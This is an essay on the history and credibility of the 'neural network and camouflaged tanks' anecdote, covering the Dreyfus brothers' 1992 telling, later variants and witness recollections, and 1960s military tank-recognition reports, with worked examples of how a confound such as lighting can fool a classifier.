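# The Dreyfus brothers' story of the neural network and the camouflaged tanks

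## The tank story as the Dreyfuses told it

In the tank story, an anecdote about machine learning, an army trains a computer program to tell photographs of woods with tanks in them from photographs of woods without. The program does very well on those photographs but no better than guessing on new ones. It had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy day. Teachers and writers have repeated the story since the early 1990s as a warning about what a program may learn from its examples, but nobody has found a record of the event. The earliest printed version collected in the web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is from 1992, by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus.

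Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher, were both professors at the University of California, Berkeley. They were critics of rule-based artificial intelligence, which tries to express intelligence as symbols and explicit rules. They had higher hopes for connectionism, which tries to explain or produce intelligence with neural networks, but they doubted that it would achieve common sense.

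A neural network is a system of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, and a learning rule uses examples to adjust the strengths until the network gives the desired outputs. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, point out that the modeller still decides which features of a situation to feed in, how to code them, which examples to use, and what the right output is for each example. But the modeller does not supply a rule for getting from input to output. The network develops its own way of doing that, and the modeller may have no idea what it is.

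The network in the story is a perceptron, a design that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold and no if it is below. Training changes the weights. For a photograph, the inputs could be the brightness of each point. More complex versions first pass the picture through a layer of fixed units, each of which responds to some pattern in one patch of the picture, and then apply the adjustable weights to the units' outputs.

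### The story, step by step

The brothers set the story in the early days of the perceptron, when the army decided to train a network to recognize tanks partly hidden behind trees. The researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks clearly sticking out from behind the trees. (In many later tellings, the tanks are camouflaged.) The researchers used some of the photographs as training pictures, the labelled examples that the learning rule uses to adjust the connection strengths, and the network learned to tell the two sets apart.

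They had kept back other photographs from each set. These came from the same collection as the training pictures but were not used in training, so they tested generalization, meaning how a network responds to inputs it was not trained on. The network sorted these pictures correctly too, which impressed the army even more. As a last check, the researchers took new photographs in the same wood and tried the network on them. This time it could not distinguish trees with tanks behind them from plain trees at all. Someone then found the explanation, which was that the training pictures without tanks showed cloudy weather and those with tanks showed sunny weather.

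The weather in this story is a confound, a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the collected pictures. It is also an unintended feature, which is a property of the data that a network uses to give right answers even though its makers did not mean it to.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus say the network had learned the difference between a wood "with and without shadows". Later tellers say it detected the colour of the sky or the total light in the picture, and several of them put the tanks under cloud. In the brothers' version the tanks stand in the sun, and the network relies on the shadows in the wood. The brothers leave out most other details, including the year, the place, the number of photographs, the scores and the name of anyone involved, even the person who noticed the weather.

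The Dreyfuses told the story to show that a network can correctly sort every example its makers give it and still generalize based on a feature the makers never intended.

### Why the held-out pictures could not expose the fault

Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose each photograph is a grid of *n* points, and each point has a brightness *x* between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A sunny picture averages 0.8 and a cloudy one 0.3, with or without a tank, since a bit of tank behind a tree is too small to move the average much. Training leaves the perceptron with the same weight, 1/*n*, on every point, and with a threshold of 0.55, halfway between the two averages. It answers "tank" when

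(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* > 0.55

and "no tank" otherwise. Brightness stands in for shadows here because the arithmetic is simpler. Equal weights compute an average directly, whereas a shadow is a dark patch next to a light one, and to pick that up a perceptron would need front-layer units that respond to local contrast.

There are four kinds of picture, since each either shows tanks or doesn't and is either sunny or not. In the first collection, half the pictures show tanks, and all of those with tanks are sunny. Half of the new pictures also show tanks, but the weather is independent of the tanks, so the same share *s* of pictures is sunny with or without them.

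| Picture | Average brightness | Perceptron's answer | Share of first collection | Share of new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | 0.8 | "tank" (right) | 1/2 | *s*/2 |
| Tank, cloudy | 0.3 | "no tank" (wrong) | 0 | (1 − *s*)/2 |
| No tank, sunny | 0.8 | "tank" (wrong) | 0 | *s*/2 |
| No tank, cloudy | 0.3 | "no tank" (right) | 1/2 | (1 − *s*)/2 |

On the first collection the perceptron is always right. It scores 100% on the training pictures, and 100% on the held-out pictures as well, since those are more of the same two kinds. On the new pictures its score is the share of sunny tanks plus the share of cloudy empty woods:

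*s*/2 + (1 − *s*)/2 = 1/2.

The *s* cancels out, so the proportion of sunny pictures doesn't affect the score. If 70 of 100 new pictures are sunny, the perceptron gets 35 sunny pictures of tanks and 15 cloudy pictures of empty woods right, for a total of 50. If only 10 are sunny, it gets 5 and 45 right, again a total of 50.

This depends on tanks and weather being unrelated in the new pictures. Let *a* be the sunny share of the tank pictures and *b* the sunny share of the empty ones. With equal numbers of each, the score is 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2. The first collection has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the score is 100%. Any collection with *a* = *b* gives 50%. If the researchers had again photographed their tanks in sun and their empty woods under cloud, the perceptron would have scored 100% again and they would have been satisfied.

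So the story works only if the weather in the last batch of pictures no longer varied with the presence of tanks. The brothers do not mention this, though taking all the pictures on one day under a steady sky would be enough. The brightness perceptron would then have given the same answer to every picture, all "tank" or all "no tank", which should have been a fairly obvious clue. The brothers report only that the network could not discriminate.

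Testing a network on held-out pictures can show whether it has merely memorized its training pictures, because a network that has done so will do poorly on new ones. The perceptron in the example has learned a general rule that holds throughout the collection. To tell that rule apart from the one the army wanted, the researchers would have needed a picture for which the two rules give different answers, either a tank under cloud or an empty wood in sun, and the collection contained none. Holding back half the collection instead of a tenth would not have helped, nor would adding ten thousand more pictures from the same two days.

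Training could not correct the fault either, because the learning rule stops adjusting the connection strengths once the network produces the desired outputs, and the brightness rule produces the desired output for every one of these pictures. A perceptron can also learn the brightness rule far more easily than a rule for finding part of a tank behind any tree, at any angle. Rosenblatt's own expectations were modest. In their 1988 *Daedalus* essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote his 1962 list of the applications most likely to work: reading characters, recognizing clearly separated spoken words, and an "extremely limited" ability with pictures, or with objects against simple backgrounds. Because a wood is not a simple background, it would have been more surprising if a perceptron of that period had learned to find half-hidden tanks.

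### The texts in order of date

That 1988 essay doesn't mention tanks, though writers often cite it as the source of the tank story. It is mostly a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks, and it turns to generalization in its last three pages. The brothers write that everyone agrees an intelligent network must treat further inputs of the same type in the same way, but they ask what counts as the same type. The designer has one definition in mind. If the network makes an unexpected association, one can say that it failed to generalize, or equally well that it was using a different definition all along. The essay then discusses the designers' usual remedy, which is to restrict the network to a hypothesis space, the set of generalizations that its design allows it to learn.

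In their 1992 paper the brothers reused the first part of this passage almost word for word, but followed it with the tank story instead of the essay's discussion of hypothesis spaces. The mistaken references may well have started with readers who knew the paper and recognized its sentences in the essay.

The essay doesn't include the story, although it spends several pages on the rise and fall of the perceptron and has 67 endnotes. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the story is also absent from the 1972 edition of Hubert's book *What Computers Can't Do*. These omissions are only weak evidence that the brothers first heard about the tanks after 1988, since people leave out good stories for many reasons.

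*Making a mind versus modelling the brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) reprints the essay as a chapter of Massimo Negrotti's collection *Understanding the Artificial*. If the brothers added the tank story for that reprint, it would be their first printed telling, a year before the paper. That would partly excuse the mistaken references, although the version in *Daedalus* would still not contain the story.

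A television version also came before the paper. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* places a similar story almost 34 minutes into "The Thinking Machine", the fourth episode of a series on the history of computing by the BBC and the Boston station WGBH. The series aired as *The Dream Machine* in Britain and *The Machine That Changed the World* in the United States. The web essay infers from the episode that Hubert was already telling the story in 1990 or 1991. That may be right, since Plex's listing of the episode, *The Thinking Machine* (1991), names him as an interviewee. But it also lists Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher who had co-written the best-known critique of perceptrons, and five others, and any of the interviewees or the narrator could have told the story.

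A 1990 interview with Minsky, apparently for this series, is mild evidence that he was not the teller. In the transcript, which WGBH holds, he complains that connectionists tell anecdotes about what their networks can do and never publish what the networks cannot do. The tank story would have illustrated this complaint well, and Minsky told his own version of it in 2011, but the transcript doesn't mention tanks. Hubert is therefore the likeliest teller, though the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

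The sources also give different dates for the broadcast. The BBC showed the series on Sunday evenings in November and December, but the web essay gives 8 November 1991, a Friday, and Plex gives 7 December, a Saturday. A Turkish listing of *The Thinking Machine* (1991) gives 8 December, which is the best candidate because it was a Sunday, though the site is not very authoritative. TheTVDB's *The Thinking Machine* (1992) gives 27 April 1992 for the American broadcast on PBS. On any of the British dates, the story was on television before the year of the brothers' paper.

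The brothers' 1992 paper introduces the tanks as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), Hubert's revised edition of his earlier book, tells the story in nearly the same words but leaves out "legend" and presents it as fact. Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed the missing word and found it odd. Both texts came out in the same year, so it is possible that Hubert wrote the book's version first and the brothers added the caution for the paper.

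Unlike the paper, the book doesn't mention the perceptron and sets the story only in the early days of "this work", which makes the date even vaguer. In the paper, the researchers photograph the empty woods and then "the same woods" with tanks, and the reader learns only at the end that the weather had changed in between. In the book, they photograph the tanks "on a later day", which prepares the reader for the explanation and makes the story more coherent. The book also adds a hedge, saying that the network had "apparently" learned to tell a forest with shadows from one without. The hedge covers only this diagnosis, not whether the army ever ran the project. The moral also changes, from the need for a network that resembles a human brain to the need for one that shares human common sense.

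Neither text gives a source for the story, as Kaufman also observed. The paper has footnotes citing an article in *Scientific American* and the brothers' own book on expertise, but none for the tanks. The brothers' clearest hint about where they got the story is the word "legend", which suggests that they heard it from other people.

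## Who told the story and what witnesses remember

The brothers gave no source, so later readers looked for one. In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, opened a discussion called *Machine learning and unintended consequences* by quoting the story and admitted to having found its source online once but lost it. Another reader tentatively suggested a set of army images from Fort Carson, Colorado, which researchers on target recognition often reuse, but the army collected those images in 1993, a year after the brothers told the story in 1992. Someone else checked a textbook's pages on tanks in radar images, but they contained only ordinary instructions for recognizing tanks. The oldest version anyone in the discussion could find was the brothers' paper.

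Jeff Kaufman, who took part in the discussion, expanded his comments into the 2015 post *Detecting Tanks* and concluded that someone had probably made the story up. He gave three reasons. Even the earliest tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he thought it could have happened only five or ten years before they wrote. The story lets readers feel superior to people who were experts at the time. And many people must have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to correct the record.

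The first reason became much weaker in 2017, when a commenter pointed Kaufman to a 1964 paper on recognizing tanks and he corrected his dates. After thirty years, people may know even a true story only as a legend. The second is weak because experts make embarrassing mistakes too. The third is better, but it depends on people admitting their failures. Minsky (2011), in *Why we should publish failures in AI research*, complained, much as he had in 1990, that researchers in his field hardly ever do, partly because they might lose their company funding if they published a failure. One of Kaufman's readers also wrote that a PhD supervisor used to tell the story and seemed to have more direct knowledge of it. Someone asked where and when it happened, but the archived copy of *Detecting Tanks* contains no answer.

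Gwern Branwen describes the most thorough search in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Gwern looked for tellings in Google Books, Google Scholar, web forums and Twitter, ordered them by date, followed up any sources they cited, and compared the details. Most cited no source. The rest cited fairly recent texts, such as the brothers', and Gwern could trace the story no further back. Gwern counts this against the story, because a distorted account of something real usually leads back to an obscure document that resembles it. For example, people often say that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding meeting of AI, expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. Their proposal survives, and it asks for ten people to work for two months towards "a significant advance" on one or more problems.

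Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell say in a 1994 tutorial on neural networks in chemistry, which Gwern quotes, that the BBC television programme *Horizon* discussed the story "some time ago". They may have been thinking of the BBC's 1991 series on computing, since the tanks in their version stand in the sun, as they do in the brothers' version. If there was a separate *Horizon* episode, Gwern doesn't identify it.

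A search like this finds what people printed or posted. It misses classified reports, and it misses most lectures and conversations, where people usually seem to have heard about the tanks.

### The versions

Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories called the story "possibly apocryphal" in RISKS Digest (1994), an internet newsletter on the hazards of computers, and asked whether anyone knew if it had happened. In Neil Fraser's *Neural Network Follies* (1998), the story takes place in the 1980s, and the Pentagon plans to give every tank a camera and a computer that would warn the crew of threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay on why examples may fail to convey human values to an AI, that he had come across several versions of the story but had never tracked down an original. Marvin Minsky told his version in the Web of Stories video *Embarrassing mistakes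 in perceptron research* (2011).

| Telling | Who ran the project | What gave the pictures away | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | The army | Shadows (tanks in sun) | The researchers took new photographs |
| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | Not stated | Weather (tanks in sun) | The network failed on a new set of pictures |
| Pereira in RISKS Digest, 1994 | A US defence contractor | Average intensity | The client supplied new images |
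| Fraser, 1998 | The Pentagon | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon ordered new photographs |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | The US Army | Weather (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Minsky in Web of Stories, 2011 | An American research institution | Two rolls of film, developed differently | Not stated, but within "a few hours" |

Fraser and Yudkowsky also give numbers that the brothers do not. In their versions, the researchers take 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, and hold back half of each kind. In Gwern's collection of tellings, these figures first appear in 1998, six years after the brothers' paper. Gwern notes that the image counts match those in the 1964 paper that Kaufman's commenter found. The figures may come from real research that reached Fraser by word of mouth, or the match may be a coincidence.

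Other versions differ more widely. In some that Gwern quotes, the network has to tell real tanks from plywood ones, or NATO tanks in sunny Arizona from Warsaw Pact tanks on the winter steppe. In a 2002 lecture at Rice University, it controls unmanned tanks in the 1991 Gulf War, which start firing wildly on hazy days. In Blay Whitby's 2012 version, the older researchers become suspicious when the network labels a picture "tank" even though a sand dune hides the tank completely.

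These versions can't all be true, and the later ones are almost useless as evidence about the event, since somebody evidently changed the story along the way. They also aren't independent of one another, so their agreement is about as much evidence as a single account. Fraser ends with a joke that the military now owned a multi-million-dollar computer that could tell whether it was sunny. A 2003 textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur has the same photo counts, the same colour of the sky and nearly the same joke. Fraser warns that the story might be apocryphal, but Null and Lobur write that the US military carried out such a project.

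Something may still have happened despite the contradictions, since people also garble true stories, as they did with the Dartmouth proposal. In most versions, a machine trained to find tanks relies on a difference in light instead. That shared core could come from a real event or a good joke, and comparing more versions won't settle which.

### What Fredkin and Minsky remembered

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said the story came from him, in an email to Yudkowsky that Gwern quotes in full and dates to 26 February 2013. In the early 1960s Fredkin founded an imaging company in Los Angeles that did much of its work for the military. He wrote that about half a century before the email, he was at a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. (Early networks often had randomly wired connections.) At the end he stood up and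 said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy one. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

Fredkin remembered making a conjecture at a real talk. He didn't report that anyone tested it, that the speaker accepted it, or that the network ever failed. If his memory is right, the pictures shown at the talk did differ in brightness, but he couldn't tell from seeing them what the network had learned.

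The memory was also fifty years old, and by 2013 Fredkin could have heard the full story many times. His details closely match the brothers' version. In both, the same place is photographed twice, with tanks in sunshine and without them under cloud. Their version may come from his remark, or it may have influenced his memory of the remark. He was in a position to know that he had made the remark, but he could only infer that other people's stories came from it. Gwern argues that Fredkin was well connected in a small field, so he would have heard if anyone had proved him right, and would have said so in the email. That seems reasonable, but the argument is weaker if the army kept the results secret.

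Minsky's testimony is stronger evidence for a similar story about music than for the tank story. In the Web of Stories recording he first describes a friend in Italy who trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that in a bottom corner of each page (he says the left, then the right) one set had single whole notes, while the other, he thinks the students', usually had four quarter notes, so that corner was enough to tell the two sets apart. The friend went through the data and told him he had guessed right. This too is a memory from decades earlier, and no document supports it, but Minsky saw the scores himself and his friend checked the guess. His account makes it fairly likely that at least one early perceptron learned an unintended feature without its owner noticing.

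Then he says that a similar thing happened in the United States, at "one of our research institutions". Minsky names nobody, gives no date and shows no sign of first-hand knowledge. His version, in which a laboratory finds within hours that it developed two films differently, is easier to believe than one in which a project fails in front of the Pentagon. He had been telling some form of the story for years. According to Gwern, Tom White recalled a version from Minsky's MIT classes in about 1997, in which the results were apparently classified.

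Two other people remember hearing the story before the brothers printed it. In 2017, Chris Brew recalled hearing it in 1984, "with pigeons instead of neural nets". An anonymous reader told Gwern they heard it in 1990 on a master's course in knowledge-based systems, almost certainly from the lecturer Libor Spacek. The same reader remembered reading about a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program meant to distinguish Russian, European and American tanks had learned to find trees, because the Russian tanks were in forests and the American ones were on open ground. The reader couldn't recall where that account appeared.

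These are old memories of hearing the story, so they can't show that it was true. But if the dates are right, people were telling it before both the BBC series and the brothers' paper, so the brothers did not invent it.

### From a question to a story

Gwern thinks that the tank story grew out of Fredkin's question, and proposes seven steps. The evidence for them is uneven.

1. Between about 1960 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of the electronics company Philco present their work on finding tanks in aerial photographs, with Fredkin in the audience. The Philco project left papers. Fredkin's email puts him at a talk about tanks but doesn't name the speaker, so it is a guess that this was the talk.
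2. Fredkin asks whether the network has only learned brightness. His email is the sole evidence.
3. Nobody can answer on the spot, and the question stays open. This is a guess.
4. People who like the question repeat it, until the possible flaw becomes an actual flaw. This is also a guess, and the theory depends on it.
5. Nobody contradicts the rumour, because the army classifies the project's reports and the money goes elsewhere. Kanal described the secrecy and the lost funding in 1991. It is a guess that there was already a rumour for him to contradict.
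6. Tellers fill in what is missing, such as why the brightness differed and how the researchers found out. The printed versions show this happening from the 1990s on. For earlier decades there is little more than Brew's memory of the pigeons.
7. A version reaches Hubert Dreyfus, who publishes it, and his text becomes the standard one. The publication is certain, but how he heard the story is unknown.

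Another problem with the first step is that Fredkin remembered a trained network, whereas Kanal wrote that his team estimated the weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training. A listener could easily blur that distinction after fifty years, but Fredkin may also have been at a different talk. The last step seems overstated. Gwern suggests that careful writers correct variants to match the Dreyfus text more closely, yet Fraser and Yudkowsky reverse the weather, so many people must have learned the story elsewhere.

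No one recorded the fourth step for the tanks, but something very like it happened more recently to a story about wolves. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) tested LIME, their method for showing which parts of an input led a program to its output. They needed a bad classifier, so they deliberately trained a simple one, using features from an existing image network, on 20 photographs picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

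They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the other two misidentified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

In June 2017, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote an article about a neural network that was supposed to tell dogs from wolves but had learned to look for snow and grass instead. Gwern traced the example to the LIME paper, whose researchers had chosen the photographs to produce this result. Nikolaychuk doesn't mention this, and presents the network as one that "learned incorrectly". Within sixteen months of the paper's publication, a deliberate demonstration was being retold as an accident, even though anyone could look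 up the original. Fredkin's remark had no published original and about thirty years to change. This case doesn't prove that the tank story developed in the same way, but it makes Gwern's guess more plausible.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems, lists the tank story as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, with the US government as both the alleged developer and the alleged victim. The entry calls the story "potentially apocryphal" but dates the incident to 20 September 2011 and marks the date as not an estimate. Gwern's collection includes a comment from the same day in which Thom Blake calls the story "probably apocryphal". In a note on entries that no longer fit its criteria, the AI Incident Database (2022) listed Incident 29 as a candidate for removal, but it was still in the catalogue in 2026.

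### Whether to go on telling it

Many people who tell the story warn that it may not be true. Fraser writes that this "doesn't really matter", because the story perfectly illustrates how hard it is to analyse any network with more than a few dozen neurons. In *New Dark Age*, James Bridle calls the story probably apocryphal but uses it to ask what people can know about what a machine knows.

Gwern thinks people should stop telling the tank story because fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI, and a myth can't show students how common or serious the problem it illustrates is. Nor does it help people who build tools like LIME, who need real faulty classifiers to test them on. Gwern also worries that the story makes failures seem funny and easy to spot, and so encourages people to underestimate neural networks.

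An invented example can show that a network could pass its tests for the wrong reason, so Fraser has a point if that is the only aim. But he wants the story to show that networks are nearly impossible to understand, yet in his own version somebody finds the explanation by looking at the photographs. Goodacre and colleagues conclude instead that chemists should choose representative examples, and Yudkowsky concludes that success in training guarantees nothing once the context changes. There is no record to check these versions against, so each writer can tell whichever one suits the lesson.

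Gwern would rather people used real cases. One comes from Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who was working on a program to recognize 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and the student workers naturally photographed one box at a time. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The program did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the answer, showed that it was identifying the classes by the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advises randomizing the order of the work even without knowing what might otherwise go wrong. He apparently made the error despite already knowing the tank story, since he called the error "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

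## Tank-recognition projects of the 1960s and what their records show

American contractors trained machines to find tanks in the 1960s, and some of their reports are now public. If the US Army did pay for a network that mistook sunshine for tanks, the project probably left reports. To match the story, a project must have trained a learning machine on pictures with and without tanks, with each set taken in different light. That difference must have remained in the pictures the machine received, and the machine must then have failed on new pictures.

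### The Philco project

The best-known candidate is Philco's Army-sponsored project to find tanks in aerial photographs. T. J. Harley, Kanal and three colleagues described their preliminary studies in a 1962 report on "imagery screening", or picking out the photographs worth showing to a human interpreter. Kanal and Randall presented a classifier at the 19th national conference of the Association for Computing Machinery in 1964.

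Kanal explained the design in a 1991 foreword that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes. It was much like the more complex kind of perceptron, with a first layer of units that each covered one of many overlapping patches of the picture, but Philco calculated the weights from statistics of the sample pictures instead of correcting them after each mistake. This gave no protection against a confound, because if all the tank pictures had been sunny, the difference in light would have shown up in the statistics too.

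Gwern found no failure in the 1964 paper, and no field trial or extra batch of pictures that could have exposed one. This is limited evidence that the mistake didn't happen, because a team that had made it and never tested its classifier on new pictures or in the field would have published the same sort of paper. It is more useful to ask whether a difference in light could have reached the classifier.

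### What a Laplacian removes

Philco reduced each photograph to points that were either black or white before classifying it. Part of this process was the Laplacian, an operation that replaces the brightness of each point with a measure of how much the point differs from its neighbours. For a point in a single row, the calculation is

left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × the point itself.

In a full picture, the usual version adds the values of the four neighbours (left, right, above and below) and subtracts four times the point's own value. In both versions, the result is zero wherever the brightness is even, however bright or dark the area is. It is also zero on a steady slope such as 2, 4, 6, since 2 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 0, so gradual changes across a picture disappear. Some invented rows of five points show how the operation treats different kinds of light.

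| Row | Brightness of the five points | Laplacian at the middle three |
|---|---|---|
| Dark object on pale ground | 4, 4, 2, 4, 4 | −2, 4, −2 |
| Same row, 3 added to every point | 7, 7, 5, 7, 7 | −2, 4, −2 |
| Same row, every point doubled | 8, 8, 4, 8, 8 | −4, 8, −4 |
| Empty ground under cloud | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Empty ground in sun, with the edge of a shadow | 8, 8, 3, 3, 3 | −5, 5, 0 |

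Adding 3 to every point does not change the result, because the two neighbours together gain 3 + 3 and the calculation subtracts an extra 2 × 3. Harley and colleagues wanted this effect. They wrote that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale", along with the gradual changes, which they thought hardly mattered for screening.

However, stronger sunlight tends to multiply brightness rather than add the same amount to every point, so pale ground gains more than a dark object does. When the brightness of every point doubles, the Laplacian doubles too. If the next step marks each point where the Laplacian is above 6, it will mark the object in the bright picture and miss it in the dim one, and a classifier could learn to tell the two kinds of light apart by counting marks. Philco's preliminary studies also considered correcting the brightness of the pictures beforehand, which may have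 prevented this.

Shadows are a bigger problem. The Laplacian of the empty ground under cloud is zero everywhere, but in the sun the edge of the shadow stands out, because the operation detects edges. In the Dreyfuses' version, the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them. A Laplacian would not prevent that and might make it easier.

Early in the essay, Gwern claims that the project "could not have run into the issue" because the team had assembled its training pictures correctly. Later, Gwern says only that it isn't clear whether the classifier could have relied on overall brightness. The evidence supports only the second statement.

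The photographs provide a better argument in Philco's favour than the processing does. Gwern thinks that the camera was too low for clouds to get in the way, and that the lighting was similar throughout and possibly controlled. If so, there was no confound to learn, with or without a Laplacian. But Gwern inferred this from a paper and found its description of the processing "somewhat opaque". Philco's project probably wasn't the event in the story, but it can't be ruled out.

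### Fredkin's talk and Kanal's recollection

It is also unclear whether Philco gave the talk at which Fredkin raised his objection. Fredkin remembered a meeting in Los Angeles in about 1963, whereas the 1964 conference was in Philadelphia. Kanal dates the design to 1962–63, so someone from the team could have spoken in Los Angeles earlier. But a Philco speaker in 1963 should have had an answer ready, because the 1962 report had already covered how to remove differences in brightness. Gwern wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted the black-and-white pictures. If it did, Fredkin would probably have had to ask it before the 1962 report.

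Kanal recalled that the method "worked well enough in practice" for the Army agency to classify the final reports of the previously unclassified project, so the team could not publish those results. The funding the team had expected then went to a group working on coherent optical filtering, which compares images by passing light through lenses and filters instead of using electronics. Some years later, Kanal, Harley and Randall published an article defending their approach against the optical one.

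Kanal was writing almost thirty years later about his own work, which he had good reason to remember favorably. The secrecy doesn't prove that the classifier worked, since an army may also want to hide the limits of its reconnaissance. Still, Kanal was on the project, and by his account it ended because the Army preferred a rival technology. An outsider who knew only that the reports had disappeared and the money had gone elsewhere might have thought the project had failed.

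### Learning machines for photo interpreters

Philco had competitors. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron ((Sanitized)and Conflex(Sanitized)) Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) is a memo about two briefings that agency staff attended that March. (Censors removed the names of the organizations involved from the title.) One briefing was on the perceptron, and the other was on CONFLEX I, a "conditioned reflex computer" whose builders had finished the prototype in November 1962. Both machines learned from examples, and both groups were applying them to aerial photographs.

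According to the memo, the perceptron group was now putting most of its effort into preparing the pictures. Other systems would find each object, isolate it and put it into a standard form, and the perceptron would do only the recognizing. A technical paper attached to the memo describes one way to do this. A program on an IBM 704 computer compared the brightness *A* of each point with the brightness of the points in a square frame around it. If *m* is the average for the frame and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the frame's points vary, the program treated the point as part of an object when

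*A* ≥ *m* + 2σ or *A* ≤ *m* − 2σ,

provided that the difference was at least one level on a scale of sixteen. Like the Laplacian, this test ignores anything added equally to the whole picture. It also copes much better with stronger light, because doubling every point doubles *A*, *m* and σ together.

The designers tried frames of three sizes on one photograph. A frame 16 points wide picked out a group of buildings well, but only a frame 32 points wide found a ramp for launching seaplanes. The program then had to turn whatever it found into black silhouettes on white for the recognizer. A plain difference in brightness would have had little chance of reaching the recognizer, though a shadow might have. The designers knew that shadows could cause trouble by joining two objects into one.

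They also list "tanks" among the simple objects they hoped to identify, alongside buildings, aircraft and ships. When they sort these objects by shape, they call the tanks storage tanks, so they probably never meant the armoured kind. Gwern had similar trouble with literature searches, which kept turning up neural networks for controlling industrial mixing tanks.

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built the MINOS learning machines for the Army's signal laboratory, also worked on simplifying pictures before recognition. Duda and Munson (1967), in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, summarize a photographic process that removes the shades of grey from an aerial photograph and leaves a solid outline around its important features. They suggest using it before the photograph goes into a pattern recognition machine. Their summary doesn't mention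 a tank experiment or a lighting problem, but it means that at least three groups had thought about removing brightness information before recognition.

### Tanks versus background

A fourth document comes much closer to the set-up in the story. An unnamed contractor wrote the *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which is now in the CIA's public reading room. The contractor had meant to use CONFLEX I, but its disc memory broke down, so the team wrote programs to imitate the machine on two ordinary computers.

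For the tank experiments, a scanner swept a narrow slit across each photograph at a series of angles and turned the light that came through into an electrical signal. Ten filters measured how closely stretches of the signal matched ten standard wave shapes, and counters recorded how often the match was close enough. The computer converted the ten counts into 1,000 inputs of +1 or −1 for what was effectively a perceptron. The program adjusted the weights whenever an answer was wrong, or right by too small a margin, until it classified every training picture correctly.

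The team trained the program to tell tanks from a background of natural terrain and other man-made objects, and tested it on pictures it had not seen. It got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, which the contractor combined into an overall score of 84.3%. That last number flatters the program. If *t* is the share of test pictures that showed tanks, then

0.889*t* + 0.614(1 − *t*) = 0.843,

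so *t* is about 0.83. A machine that answered "tank" every time would have scored about 83% as well. With equal numbers of tanks and backgrounds, the program would have scored about 75%. This is still clearly better than the 50% in the story, so it had learned something that separated the two kinds of picture and carried over to new ones.

The contractor doesn't compare the lighting in the two sets, so we can't tell whether the program could have used it to separate them. The pictures came from both the Army and the Air Force, and the team left any measurement of their quality for a future programme. Some of the backgrounds were snow-covered. Some of the target pictures included opaque edges and "auxiliary information", which the contractor lists without discussing whether the program might learn to recognize them. Any of these features could have been a confound if it was much more common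 in pictures with tanks than in those without.

The filters offered some protection, because they would probably have removed a simple difference in brightness. They used a modified form of statistical correlation, and the standard form doesn't change when a signal becomes uniformly stronger or its contrast doubles. The contractor never gives this as the purpose, however. The "prenormalization" of the title refers to making the answer independent of the target's position and orientation in the frame, not to the handling of brightness. In one test of this, the program recognized 178 of 206 tank images, or 86%, and did about equally well at four different angles. Every picture in that test showed a tank, so the test could not measure false alarms.

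The contractor also tried to find out which filters were most useful by comparing the counts each produced for tanks and for backgrounds. Among the filters based on sine waves, the second and third separated the two classes best. This was an early attempt to examine how a learning machine tells classes apart, but it wouldn't have settled the question of lighting, because it couldn't show whether a filter was responding to a tank, a patch of snow or a black border.

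One experiment with a different set of filters did go badly wrong. The program had to tell runways from orchards, and it classified 96.7% of the orchards correctly but only 16.7% of the runways, which means that it labeled nearly everything an orchard. The contractor doesn't explain this result. It suggests "over-training" as a possible cause of errors in general, since the program had to learn every training picture, including very poor examples of the target. That differs from the fault in the story, where the network learned a rule that worked perfectly well on the whole collection.

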